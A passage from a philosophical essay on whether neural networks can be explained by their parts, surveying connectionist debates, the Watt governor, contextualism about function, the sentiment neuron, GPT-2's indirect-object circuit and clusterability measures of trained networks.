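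Both premises are empirical. The first is not enough by itself, because it allows a case that the second rules out. Suppose that every text activated a different tenth of the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small, with no pattern to which ones. The network would use its neurons sparsely, but no group of neurons would recur, so there would be no larger parts to describe.

How sparsely a network uses its parts also depends on which parts one counts. Bushnaq and colleagues search for components that minimize the number needed on each input, so a small number is partly a product of the search. They also require the model's output to stay about the same when the supposedly unneeded components are removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. Their procedure optimizes for this too, but optimization can't guarantee success, so how closely the reduced network matches the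 original is real evidence.

Even if both premises hold, the parts might not have fixed functions. Two components active on the same input can still change each other's effects, as the middle position predicts.

### Successful interventions

The third argument is the most direct, because it concerns what happens when someone changes a part:

1. Researchers change a part, and the network's behaviour changes as they predicted, while unrelated behaviour stays much the same.
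2. The prediction would probably have failed if the part did not have the function they assigned to it.
3. So the part probably has that function.

Olah and colleagues wrote that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if they edit its weights, and they made this a standard for their own work. Rabiza describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic split a 512-neuron layer of a language model into more than 4,000 features and found that activating particular features had predictable effects on the output. Bushnaq and colleagues edited the weights of a small language model by hand to change how it predicts emotions, which they present as a proof of concept.

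The first premise has to be tested by experiment, and its second half is easy to neglect. Alcohol reliably slurs speech, but nobody concludes that it acts on a part of the brain devoted to speech, because it also affects balance, memory and judgement. An intervention on a network is similarly weak evidence for a separable part unless researchers also check its effects on a wide range of unrelated texts. Williams and colleagues call support for intervention a key virtue of mechanistic explanations, meaning that a good explanation gives control. The argument here has to infer the explanation from control, but people can often control things that they explain wrongly.

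The second premise is weaker when the prediction is vague. A prediction that the model will talk more about dogs could come true for many reasons, whereas a hand-built circuit is unlikely to respond to the same curves at the same angles as the learned one by chance. The premise is also weaker when the experiment removes a part, because other parts may compensate for the loss.

A convincing intervention establishes what one part does on the inputs that researchers tested. Extending that conclusion to whole networks requires the further premise that such parts are typical, but published successes are a biased sample. Olah and colleagues accepted that claims about circuits are much narrower than claims about a model's overall behaviour, but thought that with enough effort researchers could break the broader claims down into claims about circuits. This would be feasible only if circuits interact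 weakly enough for researchers to combine the smaller claims, so it assumes near-decomposability again at a larger scale.

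## The case against parts, from connectionism to today

Holism is the view that functions assigned to a system's parts do not usefully explain its behaviour. Philosophers argued about it long before language models, in the 1980s and 1990s debates over connectionism, a research programme that models thinking with networks of simple units. The early arguments start from how these networks represent things.

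### Distributed representations

In a local representation, each unit represents one item. In a distributed representation, many units together represent each item, and each unit helps represent many items. Ten on-off units can represent only ten items locally, but they have 1,024 possible patterns for distributed representations.

This makes single items hard to localize, but it does not rule out modules. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called it a common confusion to think that distributed representations conflict with the evidence for localization of function in the brain. A system still needs different modules to represent completely different kinds of thing at the same time, and the distributed representations are inside these modules. For example, a brain could have a region for recognizing faces even if no neuron in it stood for a particular face.

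The philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed a stricter definition. In his thesis, *Distributed Representation*, he argued that the essence of distribution is "semantic superposition", which means that a system represents several contents over the same space. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* quotes his later chapter "What is the 'D' in 'PDP'?" (1991), where he defends this definition because it excludes many kinds of representation but covers nearly all the standard examples of distributed ones. (PDP, or parallel distributed processing, is another name for connectionism. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, discusses how the older idea relates to superposition in today's networks.)

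### A network that stores sixteen propositions

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, based an argument against parts on this kind of storage. They targeted the everyday idea of a belief. We ordinarily assume that people can lose one belief and keep the rest, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. We also assume that one belief or desire can cause an action while another that could have caused it does not. Alice may have two reasons to go to her office, to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, but perhaps only one made her go.

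Conventional computer models fit these assumptions. Ramsey and colleagues quote Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988), who wrote that such models need a distinct symbolic expression for each state of affairs they can represent. Each expression can then cause an output. *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (van Gelder, 1989) describes the related complaint that connectionist models lack representations built from constituents, as sentences are built from words. Paul Smolensky (1988), who was sympathetic to connectionism, accepted that one cannot in general trace a network's failure to a particular state or component.

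To illustrate the problem, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge sixteen propositions, such as "dogs have fur" (true) and "fish have legs" (false). It has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight of the inputs encode the animal and eight encode the property. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The network stores the propositions, since it judges all sixteen correctly.
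2. Many weights and hidden units contribute to each judgement, and each of them also helps to store other propositions.
3. So no distinct part of the network represents a single proposition.
4. So it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one particular proposition helped to cause an output.

They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "fish have eggs". It differed from Network A in many places, and they could not single out any of the differences as encoding the new proposition.

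The input code confirms the second step. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight inputs, so 32 of the 64 weights between the inputs and the hidden units contribute to the answer. Two inputs are on for all three animals, so their eight weights contribute to every judgement. The network also can't just add a score for the animal to a score for the property, because dogs have fleas but not scales, and fish have scales but not fleas. But some of this sharing of weights comes from the code that Ramsey and colleagues chose, not from what the network learned.

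The comparison with Network B is weaker evidence, because two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions from different random starting weights would also differ throughout. Widespread differences therefore do not show how a network stores the seventeenth proposition.

Ramsey and colleagues claimed only that if models like this are right about human memory, beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them do not exist. In a later reply to the philosopher Andy Clark, Stich again limited the claim to certain sorts of connectionist models. Frances Egan objects in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that our everyday psychology would not be false merely because connectionism failed to vindicate it, just as quantum physics does not show that there are no tables. For explaining networks, the third and fourth steps matter more than whether anyone has beliefs.

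### Where a stored item could be

Some critics replied that the propositions are in the activations, not the weights. When Network A receives "dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which can be treated as a point in four-dimensional space, and each proposition has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last for years, whereas an activation pattern lasts only while the network processes the input, and a network has only one such pattern at a time. Critics could instead identify a belief with the lasting disposition to produce a pattern. But all these dispositions depend on the same weights, so Ramsey and colleagues saw no way for one to be active while another is idle.

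The point about duration is a good objection to treating activation patterns as beliefs, but it matters less for explaining a network's output. A mechanistic explanation of an output needs states that occur while the network is producing it, and these can be short-lived.

Another reply uses cluster analysis, which groups inputs that produce similar activation patterns. Ramsey and colleagues had complained that networks storing "dogs have fur" share nothing relevant that connectionist theory could describe. However, networks with very different weights might still form the same clusters. Network A correctly judged that cats have legs and do not have scales, although neither proposition was in its training data, so it may well represent cats much as it represents dogs. But one would also have to show that the network uses the clusters, for instance by moving an activation pattern from one cluster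 to another and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might contain a hidden code that stores propositions separately, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to critics to show that this was likely. It is at least possible, even if every weight is shared. Take a network with two inputs and one output, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, that should output 3 for the input (1, 1) and 1 for the input (1, −1):

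| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First item alone: (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 0 |
| Second item alone: (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| Sum: (2, 1) | 3 | 1 |

Storing the second item changes both weights, and neither weight belongs to one item. But anyone who knows the two components can subtract (0.5, −0.5) to delete the second item and leave the first intact. On the input (1, 1), the second component contributes zero, so it is idle in the sense that Ramsey and colleagues thought shared storage ruled out. In a 1994 reply, *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel give a different counterexample to the same inference. Bushnaq and colleagues attempt a more ambitious version of decomposing weights in this way by looking for such components in language models.

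The example is favourable because the network is linear and the two inputs are perpendicular. With only two weights, a third item would interfere with the others. LibreTexts mentions a similar limit for Hopfield networks, a type of memory network, which can store only about 0.18 memories per unit, or 18 in a network of 100 units. Network A is nonlinear, so it may have no such components. One test would be to look for a change to its weights that reverses one judgement and leaves the other fifteen the same. But Network A has 73 adjustable numbers, counting a bias for each hidden and output unit, and such a change would be easy to find by brute force, so a fair test would also check propositions not used in the search, such as "cats have legs".

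### The Watt governor

In 1995, van Gelder made a more general case against parts by comparing two ways to keep a steam engine running at a steady speed. A computer program could measure the speed, compare it with the target and calculate how far to move the steam valve. James Watt's governor instead uses a spindle that the engine turns, with two hinged arms attached. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage starts to close the valve. Van Gelder argued that the program has components with separate tasks and the governor does not, and that cognition may be more like the governor. He proposed describing cognition with equations for how coupled quantities change together over time, instead of dividing it into parts.

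Bechtel replies that the governor obviously has parts with different jobs. The valve controls the amount of steam, and the arms turn the engine's speed into an angle that the linkage can use. One can even study the arms separately, by disconnecting them from the valve and turning the spindle with a motor. If one ignores friction and the weight of the rods, arms of length l with weights at their ends settle at an angle θ from the vertical, where

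cos θ = g / (lω²)

Here ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Half-metre arms settle at about 44 degrees at 50 turns a minute and about 60 degrees at 60 turns. This measurement does not depend on the steam engine. The whole loop produces the engine's steady speed but not the function of the arms, so the governor is an integrated system in Bechtel's terms.

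Bechtel agrees with van Gelder that the jobs of the governor's parts do not match the steps of the program. Someone who searched the governor for a part that compares the speed with the target might wrongly conclude that the governor has no parts. Someone who searched the modular addition network for carried digits could make the same mistake.

Guy Van Orden and colleagues defended a stronger holism about the mind, partly because the brain has so many recurrent connections. They also doubted that double dissociations, in which different injuries impair different abilities, reveal separate causes. Bechtel objects that they considered only fully isolated processing streams and total interconnection, and ignored integrated systems in between. He adds that neural networks can divide up a task. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto (1991) trained three small networks, with a fourth that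 chose between them, to identify either a letter or its location. During training, one network came to handle the locations and another the letters. But the researchers had built the system out of separate networks, so the result is not evidence that training a single network produces parts.

### Systems that do not divide

Silberstein and Chemero think that some explanations in systems neuroscience violate both decomposition and localization. They take these two steps to define mechanistic explanation, so in their view its defenders must either stretch the idea to cover these cases or accept them as counterexamples.

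In *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation*, Zednik rejects the definition. He argues that decomposition and localization are only two ways to discover mechanisms, and that researchers now have others, including computer simulation. He also argues that a system can have working parts even if it is not nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. His example is a simulated agent that Randall Beer described in 2003. It has fourteen neurons, and it moves sideways to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The neurons interact densely, and the agent's movements constantly change what it sees.

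Beer nonetheless divided the system into two components, the agent (including its brain) and the environment. He described the agent by the velocity it would settle at if its visual input stayed constant, and the environment by how the agent's movements changed that input. Together, these descriptions explained why the agent scans an object from side to side before catching or avoiding it. Changing the network's parameters also altered the agent's choices in predictable ways.

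This shows that we can describe each of two components even when they are strongly coupled. But the division leaves all fourteen neurons in one piece. Doing the same for a language model would mean separating the model from the text it reads, and we would learn nothing about parts inside the model. Silberstein and Chemero could accept Beer's explanation and still doubt that anyone can divide the brain into parts. An explanation that divided one of their own cases into parts and predicted its behaviour at least as well would be evidence against them.

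The philosopher Charles Rathkopf (2018) discusses systems in which each component's behaviour depends on interactions with many others. As with Lewontin's linked genes, the number of combinations grows rapidly. Twenty on-off components that all affect each other have about a million joint states to consider, whereas four independent groups of five have only 4 × 32 = 128. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, draws on Rathkopf to argue that large networks often behave like systems without independent groups, so success with toy models does not guarantee that anyone can decompose a large one.

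### Explaining a network by its shape

Rabiza, who elsewhere defends mechanistic explanations of AI systems, offers topological ones as a complement. Topological explanations appeal to the pattern of connections in a system, or to the overall shape of its data or representations. In a standard example, the arrangement of a population's contacts helps explain why an infection spread quickly, without the need to assign a function to each person.

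Rabiza adopts a test from the philosopher Daniel Kostić. To explain an outcome, a topological property must do more than correlate with it. The outcome must depend on the property, meaning that it would have been different if the property had been different.

His clearest example comes from Chris Olah. Suppose a network has to separate numbers between −1/3 and 1/3 (class A) from numbers below −2/3 or above 2/3 (class B). A single hidden unit with a smooth, steadily rising function stretches and compresses the number line but keeps the numbers in order, so class A stays between the two halves of class B and no single threshold can separate them. Two hidden units are enough. If one activates above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, a number belongs to class A when only the first is active.

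The network with one unit fails by mathematical necessity. Topology explains why a network needs at least two units, and inspecting the weights would not explain this better. But the successful network has an ordinary decomposition, with one unit for each boundary, so it can also be explained mechanistically by what each unit does.

The evidence for trained networks is less conclusive. Rickard Gabrielsson and Gunnar Carlsson (2019) found that the first-layer filters of image networks tend to form a loop of edge detectors at gradually rotating angles. They then trained networks on handwritten digits with the first layer fixed to an ideal loop, fixed to random filters, or left free to learn. The networks with the ideal loop were substantially more accurate on photographs of house numbers. Rabiza notes that this shows the loop is enough to improve generalization, but that nobody tested removing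 a learned loop from a network. If the network performed just as well without it, the loop would not explain the performance. The loop is also an arrangement of edge detectors, which are good candidates for parts.

Rabiza admits that many of the explanations he reviews are only "candidate explanations", because researchers have shown correlations but not dependence. Many also concern a network's overall accuracy. One exception explains single predictions by identifying connections in the input data, such as a person's friendships, whose removal would change the prediction, but this describes the data rather than the network. Training doesn't change a transformer's wiring, so a topological explanation of what it learned has to be based on shapes in its weights or activations.

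### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make the most sweeping recent attack in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published online in AI Frontiers. They argue that AI models are complex systems, with many weak, nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components. Scientists study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists, for example, do not predict the weather by tracing every molecule.

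Weak connections alone do not make a system holistic, since Simon's nearly decomposable systems have them too. It also depends on whether their effects add up or cancel out. A thousand links of strength 0.01 that all push in the same direction have ten times the effect of one link of strength 1, while links that mostly cancel out have little effect. Finding out which is true of a particular network requires measuring the combined effect of its weak links.

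Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph. If someone could, a much simpler model might have done the same job. A short summary would also leave out the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and the risks often lie in those cases.

This argument is convincing against a short explanation of a whole model. But an explanation by parts can be very long in total if people can read it a piece at a time. Suppose a billion one-kilobyte pages describe a terabyte of weights, and each page at the next level up summarizes ten pages below it. Nine levels of summaries end in a single page, and a reader could start there and reach any detail by reading ten pages in all. This works only if each page makes sense without most of the others. That is the assumption of near-decomposability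 again, and a model's size does not determine whether it is true.

Their other evidence is a list of disappointments:

- In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but with a different dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds.
- In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding components of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that were involved in one task. The components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
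- In March 2025, DeepMind researchers said they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few learned directions. These had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

These results count against neurons with one fixed meaning and against particular methods of finding parts. They are less of a problem for the middle position, which the philosopher Daniel Burnston defends for brains, because on that view a part's function shifts with context. Hendrycks and Hiscott also mention saliency maps, which highlight the important regions of an input and sometimes barely change when researchers randomize a model's layers. But saliency maps do not divide a network into parts, so their failure is weak evidence about whether it has any.

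Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying representations instead of neurons and circuits. Their preferred approach, representation engineering, looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then amplifies or suppresses them. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. They also note that models often keep much of their behaviour when entire layers are deleted, and conclude that the organization between components matters more than the components themselves. Redundancy among layers could also explain why the behaviour survives.

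It is unclear how far this alternative gives up on parts, since a pattern spread across many neurons can itself be a part. As with other interventions, an important test is whether unrelated behaviour stays the same. If amplifying a pattern for honesty also changed a model's arithmetic, tone and knowledge of history, this would be better evidence for holism, but it would make the method less useful. The clearest evidence against Hendrycks and Hiscott would be an account of a large model's components that correctly predicts the model's behaviour in rare cases that nobody examined while developing the account.

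## The middle position: integrated systems whose parts depend on context

Someone can agree with holists that a part's function changes with its surroundings and still think that the system has parts. Burnston defends this view for the brain in *Getting over Atomism*. He argues that the usual arguments for holism refute only atomism, his name for the view that a part's function is fixed independently of the system it belongs to. His alternative, contextualism, allows a part's function to change with context.

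Atomism combines two conditions:

- **Intrinsicality:** one can specify a part's function with only limited reference to the rest of the system.
- **Priority:** the intrinsic functions of the parts explain what the system does, and explanation runs only in this direction.

"Limited" allows for normal background conditions. A muscle fibre can move a hand only if there is a hand and the nerves send the right signals. An atomist holds that a change in these conditions can stop a part from working but can't give it a different function. On this view, each part has roughly one function, and the system can do something new only by recombining a fixed set of functions.

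Holists point to three properties of complex systems that conflict with this:

- **Context sensitivity:** events outside a part can change its function.
- **Interactive dynamics:** a part's function depends on the timing of interactions in the system.
- **Network dependence:** a part's function depends on the pattern of connections.

Burnston agrees that all three are incompatible with atomism, but he thinks holists such as Silberstein and Chemero are wrong to infer that such systems cannot be decomposed. In his view, a brain is decomposable if researchers can specify what each part does in a given context, and if different parts vary in different ways as the context changes.

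### One brain area with several functions

Neuroscientists usually describe the visual area MT as processing motion. Burnston points out that 94% of its cells also respond to depth, and that their activity predicts how animals judge depth. One can't divide MT into a motion part and a depth part if the same cells do both. The broader description, that MT "processes visual information", is equally true of many other areas.

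If a brain area has several functions, something has to select the right one. Burnston proposes that this happens through multiplexing, in which background activity changes what the same cells contribute. Neurons fire amid slower electrical oscillations in the surrounding tissue. A cell might fire equally often for light and dark stimuli, but at the peak of an oscillation for dark and at the trough for light. The timing of its spikes would then distinguish the stimuli even though their number would not.

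Burnston's main example is a 2012 experiment by Canolty and colleagues, who recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys as they either reached for a target or moved a computer cursor using an electrode implanted over the same cells. Individual cells fired in a different relation to the background oscillation in each task, and the patterns returned when the monkeys repeated a task. He concludes that the cells had one function in each context.

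An atomist could reply that the cells sent movement commands in both tasks, and that the experimenters connected those commands to a cursor. The firing patterns show that something in the brain changed with the task, but not necessarily the cells' function. Burnston also acknowledges that the studies he relies on are generally correlational, though other researchers have intervened on the oscillations. In mice, for example, disrupting the synchrony between two regions impaired memory encoding.

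Another of his examples is a more direct problem for holists. People who had explored a virtual town recalled either which shops were close together or the order in which they had visited them. Three brain regions synchronized at 1–4 Hz when people recalled distances and at 7–10 Hz when they recalled the order. The researchers also measured how central each region was in the network, which is the kind of global property that Rathkopf thinks explains a system when decomposition fails. They used this measure to propose that one region, which includes the hippocampus, has the specific job of coordinating the others.

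In 1997, Bechtel defended a milder view, which he called weak modularity, on which parts keep a first-order independence. He later moved closer to contextualism in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, where he argues that Simon's near-decomposability fits the brain poorly because the brain is a small-world network. Most connections in such a network are local, which allows clusters to specialize, but a few long-range connections let distant activity change what a cluster does. On this view, localizing an operation is a first approximation that researchers have to revise as they discover these influences. Bechtel still thinks they can describe the parts, if necessary with equations that include the influence of other parts.

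### A neuron for sentiment

Bechtel and Richardson's categories also help sort findings about artificial networks. The best-known simple localization is probably the "sentiment neuron" that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever describe (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017). It is one of 4,096 units in a recurrent network they trained on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte of text, usually one character.

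Radford and colleagues found one unit in a network whose value tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Using this unit alone, they classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all the units. When they fixed the unit's value during text generation, the network produced positive or negative reviews accordingly, although the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences. They suggested that this unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the network retained.

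Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that information about sentiment was spread widely through the network. When they trained classifiers on the network's units without the sentiment neuron, accuracy on the film reviews fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%. On a set of shorter texts, 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than the neuron. But they removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs, not from the running network, so their result does not show which units the network relies on when it writes. The experiment by Radford and colleagues is better evidence about that, though it shows only that the neuron can steer the text, and other units may also play a role.

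The label "sentiment" also needs qualifying. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of each short text, the accuracy of a classifier using all the units fell from about 92% to 52%, so the final values mostly reflected the latest words. According to OpenAI's blog post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the network also did worse the more a text differed from a review.

Later researchers also localized sentiment, but to a direction in activation space. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that a single direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of models and tasks, and that intervening on this direction affected the models' behavior.

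### The indirect-object circuit

The standard example of a complex localization in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues. They studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model scored it above "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the remaining name.

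Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced a head's influence on later components with the influence it had in a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" changed. They ended up with 26 of the 144 attention heads, in seven classes. The main steps are:

1. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction Heads do the same job by another route. They attend to "went", the word after the first "John", where Previous Token Heads have stored information about "John".
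2. At the last word, "to", S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for subject) pick up this information from the second "John". They then send a signal that turns the next heads away from "John".
3. Also at "to", Name Mover Heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The other two classes are Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and Backup Name Mover Heads, which take over if someone removes the Name Movers.

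The labels have experimental support. The Name Movers' weights copied a name successfully more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with averages, the circuit retained 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

Wang and colleagues used averages from sentences with the same grammatical template, which preserved information common to those sentences, such as the fact that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains why the model predicts one name rather than the other, but not why it predicts a name at all. The experiments also left the MLP layers in place, and the model could not do the task without the MLP layers after the first. The account seems incomplete even for the heads. They searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full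 model differently, and found some for which the difference was almost as large as the model's original preference between the names.

They also predicted that if the model detects repeated names, an extra sentence mentioning Mary again should cause more errors. With that sentence added, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while an extra mention of John caused no such increase. However, the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the analysis did not cover.

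*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit on two variants of the task that the algorithm above should not be able to solve. The circuit still solved them, and most heads behaved nearly as before. This suggests that the operations of the individual heads carried over to the variants better than the algorithm that summarizes what they do together. The full model did worse than the isolated circuit, so components outside the circuit must have interfered on these prompts.

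The heads are not specific to indirect objects either. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found most of the same components in a circuit for recalling the colour of an object mentioned earlier. A head could do the same thing in both tasks, so this reuse does not settle whether atomism is true of the heads.

Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it partly because new findings can be compared with the existing circuit. But GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and Wang and colleagues found signs of more complex behaviour in GPT-2 medium, the next larger version.

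### Is any network integrated?

According to Bechtel, researchers move from a complex localization to an integrated system when they find feedback. The sentiment neuron is the standard example of a simple localization, but it comes from a recurrent network, where feedback lets all the units influence one another over time.

In a transformer, later layers can affect earlier ones only through the tokens the model has produced. For instance, once the model has written "Mary" and continues the text, its early heads can detect that the name is repeated. This feedback carries little information, since one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, whereas the residual stream in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers for each token. The indirect-object experiments did not involve this feedback because they looked at only one predicted token.

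But parts can modulate each other without feedback. The S-Inhibition Heads change the query vectors that determine where the Name Movers attend, rather than giving them a name to copy. Suppose a Name Mover gives "Mary" and "John" a score of 2 each, and ignore all other words. It then divides its attention equally between them. If the S-Inhibition Heads lower the score for "John" to 0, "Mary" gets e²/(e² + 1), or 88% of the attention. The Name Mover still copies whatever it attends to, so one can describe its operation separately even though another part controls what it copies. This is close to what Bechtel means by weak modularity.

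The Induction Heads are a harder case. Researchers first described such heads as continuing repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, the heads raise the score of B when A appears again. In the indirect-object circuit, their output instead helps indicate the position of the first "John". Whether their function has changed depends on whether "function" means what a head computes or how the rest of the network uses the result. Intrinsicality allows only the first meaning. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the position signal arises, so the same computation may serve both purposes.

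When a transformer computes one token, some of its parts modulate others, but influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones. It therefore isn't an integrated system if the term requires feedback.

### How many contexts are too many?

If a part's function varies with context, an explanation of it might become a long list of special cases. Twenty yes-or-no properties of a text can define more than a million contexts, and a table with a million entries would not explain much. Burnston considers a similar worry, that contextualism leaves only a "hodgepodge of single cases".

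He replies that researchers can discover which changes of context matter. MT represents depth whether or not an object is moving, so researchers can treat moving and stationary objects as one context when studying this function. If only three of the twenty properties affect a part, eight entries are enough.

A rule can also replace a table of a head's outputs. With 100 names, there are 9,900 ways to choose who gives the drink and who receives it, so a table for a Name Mover head would need 9,900 entries. All of them are covered by the rule that the head copies the name it attends to and that other heads direct its attention away from repeated names.

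But a rule that covers every case seems to help the atomist, because the head then always has the same function and the context only provides different inputs. This probably describes the Name Movers correctly, at least on the prompts researchers have tested. Contextualism then looks unstable, because it may turn into atomism once it states such a rule, and otherwise it only lists what the head does in each context.

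The best answer for a contextualist is that some rules have to mention other parts of the system. Suppose a head copies names when a certain earlier head is active and suppresses them when it is not. This short rule makes predictions about new texts, but it violates intrinsicality because nobody could state the head's function without mentioning the other head. The number of contexts then matters less than whether the rule continues to work. Researchers could write the rule down, test it on new kinds of text, and count how often they have to add an exception. Williams and colleagues recommend behavioural studies that map edge cases and patterns of breakdown, which would be good places to look for exceptions. If the exceptions don't become rarer, the contextualist has a list of what the head does in each context rather than a rule.

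Explaining why a part has one function rather than another may also lead to a regress, since one may need to describe what other parts were doing earlier, and then what caused that. Burnston accepts that some systems may be too integrated for this regress to stop anywhere useful. But he suggests that brains may have points where one arrangement of functions ends and another begins, for example when background oscillations weaken. In a transformer, the regress always ends at the input text and the fixed weights. But if getting there required describing most of the earlier layers, explaining a single head in a late layer would mean explaining most of the network.

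## Does gradient descent produce modular networks?

If training divides a network into groups that interact weakly, explaining a single head requires describing less of the network. Researchers use "modular" in two senses. A network is structurally modular if its connections are strong within groups of neurons and weak between them. It is functionally modular if different groups do different jobs, so that removing one group impairs one ability and leaves the others mostly intact. Researchers can check for structural modularity using the weights alone, but checking for functional modularity requires experiments on a running network.

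### Clustering the weights

Early work measured clusterability, which is how well a network's weight graph divides into groups. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the nodes of this graph are the neurons, including the inputs and outputs. Neurons in adjacent layers share a link whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them, so a weight of −3 counts the same as a weight of 3. The score for a division into groups X₁, …, Xₖ is the normalized cut, or n-cut:

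n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

Here W(X) is the total strength of the links that leave group X, and vol(X) adds up the strengths of all links at each neuron in X. Each term is therefore the share of a group's connection strength that leads outside it, and a network with a low n-cut is clusterable.

Suppose neurons a and b feed into neurons c and d, with link strengths of 3 for a–c and b–d, and 1 for a–d and b–c. If we group a with c and b with d, each group has a volume of 8, and the links between the groups have a total strength of 2, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. If we group the neurons by layer instead, every link runs between the groups, so the n-cut is 8/8 + 8/8 = 2.

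Finding the best division of a large graph takes too long, so researchers approximate it with spectral clustering, which is closely related to Simon's example of heat flow in a building. If heat flowed along the graph's links, the temperature differences between tightly connected groups would last longest, just as the difference between the two rooms outlasted the differences inside them. Spectral clustering computes the k temperature patterns that fade most slowly, uses each neuron's values in these patterns as its coordinates, and groups neurons whose coordinates are close together.

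A network with a few large weights can have a fairly low n-cut by chance. The 2020 paper therefore compares each trained network with 320 copies in which the weights of each layer are randomly shuffled. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and pruning at the end of training removed 90% of their weights. Ten networks were trained on each of three sets of small images, and the algorithm divided each network into four clusters.

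| Images | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |

Five of the CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than all of their own shuffles, but these networks also learned their task badly, classifying only about 42% of test images correctly.

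The paper calls its trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", and the n-cuts support this. With four clusters, an n-cut of 1.88 means that on average 47% of a cluster's connection strength leads outside it, compared with 2% for the two rooms in the building.

An experiment with random images suggests that these clusters need not reflect anything about the world. Networks trained on 60,000 such images with random labels could not learn the labels and ended up no more clusterable than their shuffles. Networks trained without dropout on only 3,000 memorized the labels, and all ten were more clusterable than every one of their shuffles. Their mean n-cut was 1.88, the same as for Fashion-MNIST. Clusterability therefore seems to come from learning and not just from many small updates. But random images have no separable structure to learn, which is a problem for the argument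 that networks have parts because the world does, at least if the parts are clusters of this kind.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to larger networks, using fewer shuffles. Six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffles. Mid-sized networks trained on CIFAR-10 were usually not clearly more clusterable than their shuffles unless they were trained with both dropout and pruning.

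They also tested whether parallel processing produces clusters, using images made of two pictures side by side. In one version, both pictures belonged to the same class and the network had to name it. In the other, the pictures were unrelated and the network had to add their class numbers, so it could process each half separately before combining the results. Networks trained on the second version were more clusterable relative to their shuffles, as predicted, but their n-cuts were no lower than those of networks trained on the first.

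### What the clusters do

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether such clusters also have functions. They called a network locally specialized if groups of its neurons perform comprehensible sub-tasks. They used two proxies for this because judging comprehensibility directly would require a person to inspect every group.

The first proxy is importance, measured by removing one cluster's neurons from a layer and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random groups of the same size from that layer. More clusters were highly important than chance would predict, but the typical cluster often was not. Removing a typical cluster did about 1.5 times as much damage as removing a random group in one ImageNet network, but only about half as much in a mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10.

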